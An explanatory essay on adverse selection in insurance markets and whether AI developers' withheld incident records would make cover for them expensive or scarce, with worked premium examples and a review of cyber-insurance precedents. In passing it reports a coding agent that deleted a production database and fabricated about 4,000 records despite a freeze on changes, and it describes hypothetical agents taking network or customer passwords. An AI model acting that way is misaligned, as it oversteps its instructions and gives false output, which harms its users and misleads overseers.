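# Adverse selection in cyber insurance as a model for AI developers that withhold incident data

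## How insurers price a risk and what AI developers can withhold

Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier buyers to take more insurance at a given price, because they know their risk and the insurer does not. Economists consider it one of the standard ways an insurance market can fail. If everyone pays the same price, based on the average risk, safer buyers overpay and some of them leave. The average risk of the remaining buyers is then higher, so the price goes up, and in the extreme case the market disappears.

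Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among them), have detailed logs of their own systems' failures and keep much of that material private. The market for insuring them therefore looks vulnerable to adverse selection. The closest market with a track record is cyber insurance, where customers have also been reluctant to share their incidents. Whether withholding incidents would cause the market for insuring AI developers to fail also depends on whether and how insurers would use the records to set prices.

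### What goes into a premium

An insurer has to price a policy before it knows what the policy will cost, so it relies on an estimate. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), an introductory text for actuaries, sets the premium equal to the sum of expected losses, the cost of handling claims, the other costs of selling and running policies, and an underwriting profit.

Expected loss is how often claims occur multiplied by how much they cost on average. OpenActTexts' *Premium Foundations*, a chapter of an online actuarial textbook, has a small worked example. Each unit of cover produces 0.25 claims a year at $100 a claim, so the expected loss is $25. Fixed expenses add $10. Another 20% of the premium goes on costs that rise with the premium itself, such as sales commissions, and 5% goes to profit. The $35 of losses and fixed expenses therefore has to fit into the remaining 75% of the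 price:

Premium = ($25 + $10) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.05) = $46.67

Only a little over half of that price is expected loss.

The profit term is small in the example, but it includes the charge for uncertainty and capital. Losses in a given year can far exceed the average, so the insurer must hold capital to pay them, and the investors who supply that capital want a return. Under a statement of principles that the Casualty Actuarial Society adopted in 1988, the rate should include a charge for random variation around expected costs.

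The size of that charge depends on how the losses are distributed as well as on their average. A 1-in-10 chance of losing $10 million and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 billion both have an expected cost of $1 million a year, but an insurer needs far more capital to cover the billion-dollar loss. Actuaries say a distribution has a heavy tail when rare, very large losses make up much of the total. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI losses may be moving toward this pattern. It points out that once a single loss can be far larger than everything else an insurer covers, selling more policies increases the insurer's exposure to catastrophe faster than it increases the premiums available to pay for one. The report is the fullest treatment of AI insurance so far, but its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company,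 which has a commercial interest in the subject.

Insurers can also be uncertain about the odds themselves. An insurer may not know whether a developer will have a serious accident every ten years or every hundred, and it cannot work this out from a theory of random variation. It needs loss experience (a buyer's record of past incidents, claims and their cost) to estimate the odds. Full disclosure might narrow the range of plausible odds, but losses would still vary by chance even if the odds were known.

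Klein (2005), in *A Regulator's Introduction to the Insurance Industry*, describes experience rating, in which an insurer adjusts a customer's premium based on that customer's own claims history. According to OpenActTexts, this history reveals hidden information about the insured. A firm that has had three fires in five years probably has a problem that didn't appear on its insurance application.

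Insurers set prices to cover future losses, not to make customers pay back old ones. Werner and Modlin insist that past costs matter only so far as they help to estimate future ones, and that actuaries have to adjust them for whatever has changed since, such as inflation, new laws or a different mix of business. An AI developer's past costs would need many such adjustments. Last year's incidents may involve a model it has since retired, which fewer people used and which had less access to other people's computers.

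When one customer's history is too limited to be reliable, an insurer normally uses data from the whole industry. That works badly here because there are only a handful of frontier developers. Klein lists many independent and similar risks as one of the conditions for insurability, and frontier developers do not meet it whether or not they withhold data. Insurers are left with what he calls judgment rating, where an underwriter sets a price with little objective data.

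### Five terms

*Risk Loads for Insurers*, an actuarial paper, lists three ways an insurer can respond to a large risk: turn it down, pass some of it on, or charge extra. All three come up repeatedly in arguments about AI, as does some insurance vocabulary.

The **loss ratio** is losses, paid or expected, divided by premiums earned. An insurer that earns $100 million in premiums and pays out $85 million has a loss ratio of 85%. To keep 20% of premiums before expenses, it has to raise prices by 6.25%. A high ratio alone is weak evidence of hidden information, because either a bad year or a bad set of customers can produce it.

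**Capacity** is the total amount of a risk that insurers and reinsurers are willing to cover. A National Academies glossary defines it as how much liability a company, or the whole industry, can assume and still meet accepted solvency standards. If a developer wants $1 billion of cover and all willing insurers together offer $300 million, capacity is $300 million, however much the developer would pay for the rest.

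**Reinsurance** is insurance that insurers buy to pass on part of their risk. In one of Klein's examples, an insurer and a reinsurer split losses equally, so each pays $100,000 of a $200,000 loss. The reinsurer typically knows the customer only through the insurer's paperwork, so it doesn't see anything the customer withheld from the insurer.

Adverse selection in AI could involve two companies that offer voice agents for financial advice. One has strong output filters and human oversight, and the other has neither. If both face the same premium, the careful company is more likely to decide that the cover is not worth the money. Trout and colleagues use nearly the same pair to show how much products that look alike can differ.

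**Moral hazard** is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. For instance, a developer with generous cover might cut a month of safety testing that it would have funded if it had to pay the damages itself. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists the usual remedies: leave the customer with part of each loss, monitor the customer, make cover conditional on certain practices, and refuse claims when the customer breaks the terms.

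People often confuse adverse selection with moral hazard, partly because both make insured firms look worse than uninsured ones. Adverse selection concerns which firms buy insurance, while moral hazard concerns how they behave after they buy it. A count of accidents among policyholders is not enough to tell the two apart.

Adverse selection also requires more than secrecy. The developer has to know something that predicts its losses, the insurer has to be unable to find it out or price it, and the developer has to act on it when deciding how much cover to buy. A secretive developer therefore doesn't cause adverse selection if it buys whatever cover its customers' contracts require, at any price, or if its private logs don't help predict next year's losses.

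### Cyber insurance

A cyber policy typically pays a firm's own costs after an attack or a system failure, such as restoring data and replacing lost income. It also pays the claims of customers whose information has leaked. Insurers have sold such policies since the late 1990s, mainly to large companies. CISA's *Assessment of the Cyber Insurance Market* (2019), a draft by economists at the US government's cybersecurity agency, cites an estimate that 75% of billion-dollar companies in finance, retail, health care and hospitality bought some cover, compared with fewer than 5% of small and medium businesses.

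The applicant usually fills in a questionnaire about its security. At the time of the CISA assessment, pricing methods ranged from a flat rate to formulas that accounted for the applicant's controls, and even the most sophisticated depended on the applicant's own answers. According to Trout and colleagues, those answers are often wrong, sometimes through misunderstanding and sometimes through deliberate misrepresentation. Since the CISA assessment, insurers have broadly agreed on minimum controls, such as a second proof of identity at login, and some now work with cloud companies.

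Cyber risk is fairly similar to AI risk. Both have a short history and change quickly, and in both the customer knows its own defences better than the insurer does. Both also produce correlated losses, because a flaw in widely used software or a widely used AI model can affect many policyholders at once. But cyber insurers had 2.6 million policies in force in the US in 2017, and there will never be that many frontier AI customers to insure. Victims may also sue an AI developer, whereas a hacked company is usually a victim itself.

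### What a developer can keep back

"Incident data" covers several kinds of records, which differ in how easily a developer can hide them and how much an insurer could learn from them.

Claims, or demands for payment, are the hardest information for a developer to hide, because the insurer that pays a claim knows about it and a lawsuit leaves a public record. For example, Wolf River Electric, a solar company, sued Google over false statements in Google's AI search results, which the solar company blamed for tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts. But many disputes settle out of court, and suits often take months or years to resolve. A developer that settles with its own money or moves to a new insurer can sometimes avoid disclosing a claim.

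Some harmful incidents never lead to a claim. Trout and colleagues recount how a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database and fabricated about 4,000 records, despite instructions to freeze all changes. A customer can lose days of work in an accident like that without anyone demanding money for it. CISA found that even firms with cyber insurance may hesitate to file a claim, because it can bring an investigation and reputational damage that the policy does not cover. Some AI failures also go unnoticed, because an agent can keep running normally while producing plausible but wrong output. A developer cannot withhold incidents it never detected, so these failures give it no information advantage over the insurer.

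A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. If an agent obtains working passwords to a hospital network and an engineer revokes them before anyone suffers a loss, the event appears in no claims file, and outsiders will probably hear of it only if the developer tells them. Near misses may still be the best available evidence of how often disasters happen when those disasters are too rare to have a loss history. Trout and colleagues want insurers to collect data on near misses as well as on actual harms and lawsuits.

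Internal test failures resemble an ordinary insurance record even less. Developers try to make their models misbehave before release, which is called red teaming, and a failure in such a test may not hurt anyone. A test failure is weaker evidence than a real accident because somebody chose the conditions. But it is about the model the insurer will cover, while an accident report may be about an earlier one.

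A developer can also release only part of a record. The incident database that Trout and colleagues sketch has fields for the model involved, the type of harm, the estimated loss, the root cause and the technical logs. A public write-up could include most of these but omit the estimated loss, the figure an actuary needs to work out severity.

### Who might receive it

A developer can be frank with one audience and silent towards another, and the consequences depend on which.

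An AI developer's insurer wants the developer's incident record to set a price and terms. The insurer cannot force the developer to disclose it, but it can refuse to sell, charge more, or make cover conditional on the developer answering its questions. It can also receive the information in confidence, which makes it the easiest outsider for the developer to tell.

Insurers that cover a developer's customers are in a weaker position. These customers are deployers, businesses that use the developer's model in their own products or work, and their insurers generally have no contract with the developer that would let them request information. Yet a developer's mistakes can cause losses under hundreds of policies at once, because three companies account for over 80% of the market for business access to these models. The insurers' main defence is an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss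 from a policy, and Trout and colleagues recommend one for failures of the underlying model. Such an exclusion is hard to apply because, without good technical logs, it is often impossible to tell whether the model failed or the deployer set it up badly.

Regulators can compel disclosure where the law allows it, and they can use a report to order changes or warn other companies. They do not sell insurance, so they have no pool of customers for safer firms to leave. A confidential report to a regulator does not affect premiums unless the regulator shares it with insurers.

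Anyone can read published incident data, including investors, researchers, rivals and people who might sue. Publication is therefore the most useful form of disclosure for outsiders, and probably the most expensive for the developer.

### Where the disagreement lies

One position is that withheld incident records are the main problem, because insurers who cannot tell careful developers from careless ones will overcharge the careful ones or refuse to insure any developer. A second is that insurers can learn what they need through audits, tests, monitoring and policy conditions, so a missing incident history matters little. The third is that past AI incidents would be a poor basis for pricing future losses even if developers shared every one, because the technology changes too fast and the worst losses have no precedent.

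These positions partly overlap. In one report, Trout and colleagues ask for pooled incident data, recommend testing as a supplement, and expect the data to lose its value within months. The positions differ on factual questions: whether developers know more about their future losses than an insurer could find out, whether they buy more or less cover as a result, how well a test can substitute for an incident history, and how long that history stays useful. They also differ on why cover is scarce. If the cause is hidden information, opening the records should lower prices and increase capacity. If the cause is the prospect of enormous losses that hit many policyholders at once, insurers could read all of a developer's logs and still decline to offer much cover.

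## The case that hidden incident records make cover dear and scarce

The economic argument against secrecy goes back to *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which describes a used-car market where sellers know how good their own cars are and buyers know only how good cars are on average. Buyers can't tell the cars apart, so good and bad ones fetch the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and don't sell. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less, and more owners drop out.

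In Akerlof's numerical example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers at one and a half times that, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less to them will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, so they are worth an average of 0.75 to a buyer. At a price of 0.6, the average quality falls to 0.3, worth 0.45 to a buyer. Whatever the price, the cars on offer are worth on average three-quarters of it to buyers, so nobody trades.

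Akerlof assumed that all cars sell at a single price, that buyers can learn nothing about an individual car, and that traders are indifferent to risk. He made the last assumption to isolate the effect of hidden information. That assumption suits cars better than insurance, since dislike of risk is the main reason to buy a policy.

In insurance, the buyer has the private knowledge. Akerlof's example was Americans over 65, who at the time had great difficulty buying medical insurance. He argued that each price increase would drive away healthier applicants, perhaps until no price covered the claims of those who remained. The survey figures he cited are ambiguous. In 1956, hospital insurance covered 63% of people aged 45 to 54 and only 31% of those over 65. Yet insured men over 65 had average medical expenses of $70, compared with $80 for uninsured men, the opposite of what would be expected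 if sick people had crowded into the market. Akerlof took the figures as a hint that insurers were wary of older people. But an insurer that can pick out healthy applicants has a different problem from one that can't tell who is sick.

### A worked example

In a simplified example, a large group of AI firms has expected losses spread evenly from $0 to $100,000 a year. Each firm knows its own expected loss and will pay up to 1.2 times that amount for insurance. The insurer knows only how expected losses are distributed across the group. It charges every firm the same premium, has no expenses other than claims, and tries to break even.

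The average expected loss is 50, so suppose the insurer starts by charging 50. A firm buys only if its own expected loss is at least 41.7, because 1.2 times 41.7 is 50. The buyers therefore range from 41.7 to 100 and average 70.8, and the insurer loses about 21 on each policy. If it raises the premium to 70.8, firms below 59.0 leave and the average rises to 79.5. Further rounds bring the premium to 83.1, then 84.6. It stops rising when it equals the average expected loss of the firms that still buy:

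P = (P/1.2 + 100) / 2, which gives P = 85.7

At that premium, only the 28.6% of firms with expected losses above 71.4 buy cover. The rest go without, although each would have paid more than its own cover costs to provide. The insurer's books show no problem, because premiums exactly match losses. The share of firms left uninsured somewhat overstates the damage, because the firms that buy cover account for 49% of all expected losses.

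If the firms share incident records that show whether each firm belongs to the safer or the riskier half, the insurer can set a premium for each half. The same equation, with 50 in place of 100, gives a premium of 42.9 for the safer half. Firms above 35.7 in that half buy, and they make up 14.3% of all firms. The riskier half's premium stays at 85.7, because none of the safer firms had been buying at that price. In total, 42.9% of firms now have insurance, 50% more firms than before.

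More detailed records bring in more buyers:

| What the records reveal | Premium | Firms that buy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.7 | 28.6% |
| Which half a firm is in | 42.9 or 85.7 | 42.9% |
| Which quarter a firm is in | 21.4, 42.9, 64.3 or 87.5 | 67.9% |
| Each firm's exact expected loss | The firm's own expected loss | 100% |

The riskiest quarter ends up paying 87.5, slightly more than it paid when the insurer knew nothing, so those firms have a reason to keep their records closed. Because careful firms stand to gain from opening theirs, some economists expect them to do so unprompted, an effect called disclosure unravelling.

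The results depend heavily on how much firms dislike risk. If firms would pay up to 1.5 times their expected loss, the premium without any records is 75 and half of them buy. The market vanishes if they would pay no more than their expected loss, because any premium below 100 is less than the buyers' average expected loss, and at 100 only the riskiest firm would buy.

How far apart the riskiest firms are also matters. In the example, a firm at 90 can buy because no firm is much riskier. Suppose instead that, for any firm, the firms at least as risky have an average expected loss 50% higher than its own. If firms will pay only 20% more than their own expected loss, none will buy, and there is no market even though every firm wants insurance.

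### Partial cover for safer firms

Real insurers choose both how much cover to sell and what to charge for it. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) models insurers that compete on both. The customers in the model are identical except that some are more likely to have an accident. Each customer knows its own risk but the insurers don't, and each customer can hold only one policy.

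A single policy for everybody can't last in this market. A rival can offer slightly less cover at a lower price per dollar of cover, which appeals more to safer customers than risky ones. The original insurer is left with the risky customers and loses money. A pair of policies can last, with risky customers buying full cover at a price that matches their risk and safer customers paying less per dollar of cover for a policy too small to tempt the risky ones.

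For instance, suppose careful and careless firms are each worth $100 million and could each lose $50 million. The careful firms have a 10% chance of the loss and the careless ones 20%. Under a standard assumption about how much firms dislike risk (logarithmic utility), a careless firm insures the full $50 million for $10 million. A careful firm pays half that rate per dollar but can buy only about $14 million of cover. If insurers offered more at that rate, careless firms would switch to that policy.

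In Rothschild and Stiglitz's model, safer customers stay in the market but lose most of their cover because insurers can't tell them apart from riskier ones. Careless firms gain nothing from this hidden information, since they pay what they would if careful firms didn't exist. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that if careless firms admitted to being risky, careful firms would be better off and nobody would be worse off. In the worked example, by contrast, the riskiest firms pay less than they cost to insure, so they benefit from secrecy.

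The pair of policies can fail too. In the $50 million example, if fewer than about one firm in five is careless, an insurer can attract both kinds of firm with a common policy, because careful firms would rather subsidise a few careless ones than go without most of their cover. But a rival can then draw the careful firms away from the common policy, as before, so the market never settles.

Adverse selection can occur even when buyers know their risk only roughly. Rothschild and Stiglitz show that their results hold if buyers' estimates are right on average. Some hold even when buyers know nothing about their own risk, provided that safer buyers also tend to want less insurance. This supports applying the theory to AI, because a developer with a rough sense that its agents cause more trouble than a rival's could still distort the market.

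Other assumptions are harder to carry over. The model's insurers care only about expected profit and have enough money to sell every policy they expect to profit from. Rothschild and Stiglitz restrict the model to risks that insurers can spread across many customers, and mention nuclear war, floods and plagues as risks that don't qualify. Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017) object that the model's customers differ in only one way, when there is evidence that several kinds of private information matter. AI developers surely differ in cash and in fear of lawsuits as well as in risk, so a rich, careless developer might buy no cover.

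### When insurers refuse to quote

Insurers sometimes reject people without offering them a price. Hendren (2013) investigated why in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections*. Americans who have had a stroke, for example, generally can't buy insurance against the cost of a nursing home, even though regulators would let insurers charge them more. The loss is also far from certain, since fewer than a quarter of the people these insurers would reject enter a nursing home within five years.

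In Hendren's model every buyer has the same wealth, *w*, faces the same possible loss, *l*, and dislikes risk. Each knows its own probability of loss, *p*. Insurers can offer any menu of premiums and deductibles they like. They can't profitably sell anything at all if the following holds for every buyer whose loss is not already certain:

v × p/(1 − p) ≤ m/(1 − m)

Here *v* is the value of an extra dollar to the buyer after a loss, when wealth is *w* − *l*, divided by its value without a loss. The variable *m* is the average probability of a loss among all buyers at least as risky as this one. The left side is what the buyer would pay for a first small amount of cover, and the right side is what that cover costs to provide. The cost depends on *m* because any policy that attracts this buyer also attracts the riskier ones.

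Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of a loss, and the average chance among the pool of firms at least as risky is 25%. The odds of a loss are 1 to 9 for the firm and 1 to 3 for the pool, three times as high. The firm will buy cover only if a dollar after the loss is worth more than three times as much to it as a dollar before.

A complete breakdown also requires some buyers whose loss is close to certain. Otherwise the riskiest buyers will pay a little more than their own cover costs, because they have nobody worse to subsidise. Earlier models excluded near-certain losses, so some trade always took place in them, but Hendren's model allows for such losses. Attar, Mariotti and Salanié, in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections*, a comment on Hendren's paper of the same name, generalise the condition so that it depends on the cost of serving everyone at least as eager to buy as a given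 buyer. The AI developers most eager to buy may not be the riskiest, and could instead be those whose customers insist on insurance.

A later memo, *Unraveling versus Unraveling* (Hendren, 2014), showed that this kind of collapse can't occur together with the failure to reach an equilibrium that Rothschild and Stiglitz described. That failure occurs only when there are gains from trade, which a collapsed market lacks. The usual model of competition can't describe how insurers would divide those gains.

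Hendren's 2013 paper also tested the theory, using a survey that asked older Americans to estimate, from 0 to 100%, their chances of events such as entering a nursing home. He compared the answers with what happened, and used insurers' guidelines to work out which respondents they would have rejected. Among those people, the estimates predicted losses even after he accounted for the information that insurers could see. Among people who could buy insurance, he could not rule out that the estimates added nothing to that information. A market for the rejected group would have been possible only if they had accepted a markup equivalent to a tax of 82% on long-term care insurance, 66% on disability insurance and 42% on life insurance.

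Hendren's result is probably the strongest evidence that hidden records make cover expensive and scarce. Economists usually look for adverse selection by checking whether people with more insurance make more claims. If insurers have already turned away the groups with the most private knowledge, the remaining customers can show no such pattern even though a large part of the market can't get cover. Finding no such pattern among insured AI companies therefore wouldn't prove that hidden records are harmless. But an equivalent of Hendren's test would require comparing developers' forecasts of their own losses with the outcomes, for far more developers than exist.

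### From fewer buyers to less capacity

In these models, hidden information raises the premium, reduces the number of buyers or limits how much cover safer buyers can get. Hidden information alone doesn't explain why a developer might be unable to get all the cover it is willing to pay for, because Rothschild and Stiglitz's insurers never run short of money. Cover becomes scarce in that sense only if insurers and reinsurers also charge extra for risks they can't assess, or refuse to cover them.

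There are signs that hidden incident records make cover expensive and scarce. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) expect uncertainty about generative AI to lead to higher premiums and low limits. Their report, *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, was written for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank.

When hidden information has already shrunk the market, a modest charge for uncertainty shrinks it much further. If the insurer in the worked example adds 10% to its expected losses, the premium rises from 85.7 to 101.5, which is more than any firm's expected loss, and only 15.4% of firms buy. If it adds 20%, no firm buys. With full information, every firm would still buy at the 10% charge, because each would pay 1.1 times its own expected loss and is willing to pay 1.2 times.

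Refusal to insure is harder to quantify. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), Allen's paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives an example from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re. Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability, and public benchmarks had become so easy that they no longer distinguished the best models from one another. Gallagher Re's analysts concluded that insurers couldn't evaluate frontier models at all and had to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

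Insurers may add the same charge whether a developer is hiding how often its next model will cause a serious accident or doesn't know either. Opening the developer's records would help much only in the first case. A developer that doesn't know the accident rate has no private knowledge to act on when it buys cover, even if its insurer is nervous.

Hidden risk can also affect what insurers do to prevent losses. *Risk Design* (Chan, 2026), a theoretical paper, shows that good prevention services may attract the customers most likely to need them, so competition can push insurers to weaken those services. This happens only when riskier customers value the services more than safer ones do. By this logic, an AI insurer with an excellent team for containing runaway agents might worry that the team would attract riskier developers.

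### The diagnosis for AI

Insurers have a standard checklist for deciding whether a new kind of risk is insurable. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published it in 1982. Five of its nine criteria concern the losses themselves and are known as actuarial criteria, two concern the market, and two concern law and public values. Jia and colleagues applied it to generative AI:

| Berliner's criterion | What insurers need | What Jia and colleagues found |
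|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Hard to judge when nobody has systematically validated the system |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case that insurers can afford | Wrong or malicious code could cause massive disruption |
| Average loss | A moderate cost per incident | Potentially high, from fines and damaged reputations |
| Loss frequency | Enough losses to estimate a rate | Too little data now, probably enough in the medium term |
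| Information asymmetry | Buyers who don't know far more than insurers | Riskier systems may seek cover, and insurers struggle to check them |
| Adequate premiums | A price that covers costs and that buyers can afford | Uncertainty adds to the price, which may shut out small firms |
| Acceptable limits | Enough cover to satisfy buyers | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover that fits society's values | Harmful or biased content may count against it |
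| Legal permissibility | Cover that the law allows | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

They rated each criterion as a minimal challenge, some challenge or an outright violation of insurability under traditional insurance models, and they describe these ratings as subjective and open to debate. All the violations are among the five actuarial criteria. CSIS counts three violations. It consistently lists maximum possible loss and information asymmetry, but it names the third as average loss in one passage and loss frequency in another.

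CSIS goes further than Jia and colleagues, calling information asymmetry the "most fundamental failure" and arguing that every other problem becomes easier to fix once insurers can see what they are covering. This is plausible for loss frequency and perhaps for premiums, but less convincing for the maximum possible loss, which reading a developer's logs doesn't reduce. When discussing developers rather than AI users, CSIS attributes much of the low capacity to correlated losses.

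Most of the secrecy that worries CSIS also comes from AI users. Insurers don't know which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the controls they describe exist. In a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, most answers rested on opinion rather than data, partly because insurers collect little information about how customers use AI. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI published every incident, an insurer would still not know whether a particular bank has a person checking its chatbot's advice.

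There is some evidence that riskier users want more insurance. Jia and colleagues surveyed 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance across six countries and found higher demand at companies that had suffered severe AI failures, but not at those with frequent small ones. They take this pattern, which the theory predicts, as a sign of potential adverse selection. However, the survey measured what people said they would pay, and Jia and colleagues found those answers surprisingly high. A severe failure may also frighten a company without making its next accident more likely. Insurers can also charge a company more if its failure was public.

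Trout and colleagues make the adverse-selection argument more directly, and one of their examples involves developers. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from different companies' frontier models, the results varied dramatically, although the models were similar in ability and age. Trout and colleagues attribute most of the variation to safeguards, so developers probably do differ in risk in ways that their models' general ability doesn't reveal. But outside researchers found this difference by testing the models, without using incident logs.

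Trout and colleagues also limit most of their proposals to companies that build on or use frontier models, because there are enough of these companies for insurers to pool the risk. Their case is therefore mainly about deployers and doesn't fit developers well.

Both CSIS and Trout and colleagues want incident databases, and there is a good precedent in medicine. In response to rising malpractice premiums in the 1970s, American anaesthetists and their insurers began pooling confidential claims to learn what was going wrong. Insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted the resulting practices, and deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues report that the pooled claims are widely regarded as a major cause of that fall. This is strong support for sharing records, but the main benefit came from safer medicine, so it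 is little evidence about whether hidden information had been driving safer doctors out of the insurance market.

The design of a database matters for the same reason. Trout and colleagues would make voluntary reports anonymous, which should encourage companies to file them. An insurer could learn from anonymous reports how risky AI developers are as a group, but not which ones are careless. The insurer in the worked example already knows the group's risks, and it gains customers only when it learns how risky each firm is. Trout and colleagues also propose mandatory reports of severe incidents, which could provide that information if they named the company. CSIS would rely mainly on independent organisations that verify companies' controls.

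### What has to hold for AI developers

For hidden incident records to raise prices and drive out safer developers in the way these models predict, four things have to be true.

1. The records have to help predict future losses, beyond what an insurer can already see, though a rough prediction is enough.

2. Developers have to be free to choose. Akerlof quotes an insurance textbook that ties adverse selection to the "freedom to buy or not to buy", to pick an amount and to cancel. If a law made every developer carry the same cover, the safer ones couldn't leave, though they might still pay for the riskier ones.

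3. There have to be many buyers. Suppose there are only five developers, with expected losses of $10 million, $30 million, $50 million, $70 million and $90 million, and the rules are otherwise those of the worked example. The two riskiest buy, at a premium of $80 million. But if the second-riskiest had an expected loss of $55 million instead of $70 million, it would leave as well, and the insurer would have one customer and nothing to pool. With numbers this small, the price probably depends more on bargaining with each developer than on any average.

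4. Insurers have to be unable to sort developers by risk. Even a crude division into two halves raised the share of firms with insurance from 28.6% to 42.9%, and the arithmetic is the same whether the insurer gets that division from incident records, an audit or a test of its own.

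## The case that insurers can learn what they need anyway

Withholding incident records does little harm if insurers can still tell careful developers from careless ones, and they might be able to do so without a disclosure law. Careful developers have a reason to disclose their records voluntarily, and an insurer can test a model or inspect a company instead of relying on the company's own reports.

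### Why safe firms might open their files

In 1981 two economists separately explained why sellers with good news tend to share it. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* both describe a seller who can stay silent but can't lie, because the buyer can check whatever the seller shows. Milgrom's seller is a salesman who chooses which facts about a product to mention. The buyer knows that the salesman has all the facts, and so assumes that anything he leaves out is bad.

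An insurance applicant has the facts about its own risk. Suppose four AI firms have expected losses of $20,000, $40,000, $60,000 and $80,000 a year, and each has an incident file that proves its figure. The insurer knows the four figures but not which figure belongs to which firm. All four firms want cover, and the insurer charges each a premium equal to its best estimate of that firm's expected losses.

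If every file stays closed, each firm pays the average, $50,000. The safest firm can save $30,000 by opening its file, so it does. The other three firms now have an average expected loss of $60,000, and the insurer raises their premium to match. The $40,000 firm can then save $20,000 by opening its file, so it does too. The remaining two average $70,000, so the $60,000 firm opens its file as well. That leaves the $80,000 firm, which pays $80,000 whether or not it opens its file, because the insurer can infer its expected loss from its silence.

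This process is called disclosure unravelling. As in Akerlof's market, the safe firms leave the common pool one after another, but here they get insurance at a fair price when they leave. If unravelling worked perfectly, nobody would need to force AI developers to disclose anything to their insurers.

This works only if opening a file is cheap. Suppose it costs a firm $15,000 in legal fees and extra exposure to lawsuits. The two safest firms still open their files, but the $60,000 firm would save only $10,000 by doing so, so it keeps its file closed. It and the riskiest firm then pay $70,000 each. If opening a file costs $25,000, only the safest firm does it, and at $35,000 no firm does.

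The insurer also has to know that a file exists. Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), a paper about managers who may have received news that affects their company's value. Investors can't distinguish a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news, and a manager without news has no way to prove it.

Suppose four more firms with the same spread of risks seek insurance, but they never kept usable records, so they don't know their own risk and have nothing to show insurers. The two safest firms with files still open them. That leaves six firms that disclose nothing: the four without records, which average $50,000, and the $60,000 and $80,000 firms. Together they average about $56,700. The $60,000 firm would now pay more if it opened its file, so the unravelling stops there. The riskiest firm pays about $23,000 less than it costs to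 insure, at the expense of the firms without records.

How much firms hide depends on how believable it is that they have no records. If only one firm in ten had none, the premium for firms that disclosed nothing would be about $71,000, and only the riskiest firm would withhold its records.

### Would a developer open its near-miss file?

An insurer can safely assume that every frontier developer has some record of near misses. But Dye's problem still applies to individual events, because the insurer doesn't know whether the record should include, say, an incident in which an agent copied a customer's passwords. The developer can produce logs to show that an entry is real, but it can't easily prove that it left nothing out.

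The length of the file is also hard to interpret. A developer that reviews every session its agents run might record 40 near misses in a year, while a rival that reviews a tenth of its sessions records six, though it probably had closer to 60. An insurer that took the shorter file as good news would reward the developer that reviewed less. In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, good news is unmistakable, whereas a short file can mean either few near misses or little review.

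Showing the file to an insurer in confidence is less risky than publishing it, but it still carries some risk. The file may describe weaknesses that the developer hasn't fixed, and it may reach someone suing the developer, which is one reason lawyers can be wary of such documents.

Unravelling also depends on insurers charging applicants more if they withhold information. Trout expects that if a broad mandate required AI companies to buy cover, insurers would keep prices low to win market share and collect loss data, and would mostly wait to see how claims turned out. Such insurers are unlikely to penalise an applicant for withholding information.

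Insurers can fix part of this themselves by making a near-miss log a condition of cover, since a firm that has to keep a log can't claim that it has none. Trout and colleagues list incident logs and near-miss reporting among the things a thorough underwriter would ask about, and they want insurers to offer meaningfully lower premiums to applicants that grant deeper access. This is a sensible answer to Dye's problem, but the developer still decides how hard to look for near misses.

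### Testing the system instead of reading its history

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, calls the usual complaint about missing loss data "distracting and misleading". He notes that every new risk starts without a loss history, and that this is a poor guide to how well insurers will eventually price it. He thinks AI is easier to learn about than nuclear power was, because people can cheaply stress-test a live AI system, which nobody could do with a reactor. Insurers also already know what a copyright lawsuit or a public-relations scandal costs.

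Trout and colleagues propose a formula that puts test results where an actuary would normally put claims data:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system features × sector × charge for correlated losses) / (1 − profit margin)

Red-teaming helps estimate severity by showing how much damage a determined attacker can make the system do. Performance evaluations, which run the system on ordinary tasks, estimate the probability of failure. Exposure is how much the customer uses the system. If an agent handles a million requests a year and makes a $5,000 mistake in 2 of every 100,000, the expected annual loss is $100,000 before the other adjustments.

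Unlike a loss record, such tests stay current, but they measure common failures much better than rare ones. Suppose the agent completes 10,000 test requests without a serious failure. At 95% confidence, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 serious failures in a year of a million requests. Ruling out a rate above one a year would take about 3 million test requests without a serious failure, and all of them would have to resemble real use. Automation makes that many requests conceivable for a chatbot, but it is harder to see how anyone would run them for an agent whose tasks last for days.

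Trout's main precedent is cyber insurance, where many insurers no longer rely on questionnaires alone and continuously scan their customers' systems for weaknesses. Some of these scans run from outside the customer's systems and take minutes.

Trout and colleagues offer some evidence that this pays. They find that the gap in loss ratios between the lowest and highest quartiles of large American cyber insurers grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. They attribute this to better selection and prevention. But they sorted the insurers by the same loss ratios they were comparing, so luck alone would produce a gap, and a bad year would probably widen it. Insurers known for active monitoring, such as Beazley, also report low loss ratios, which gives that explanation some support.

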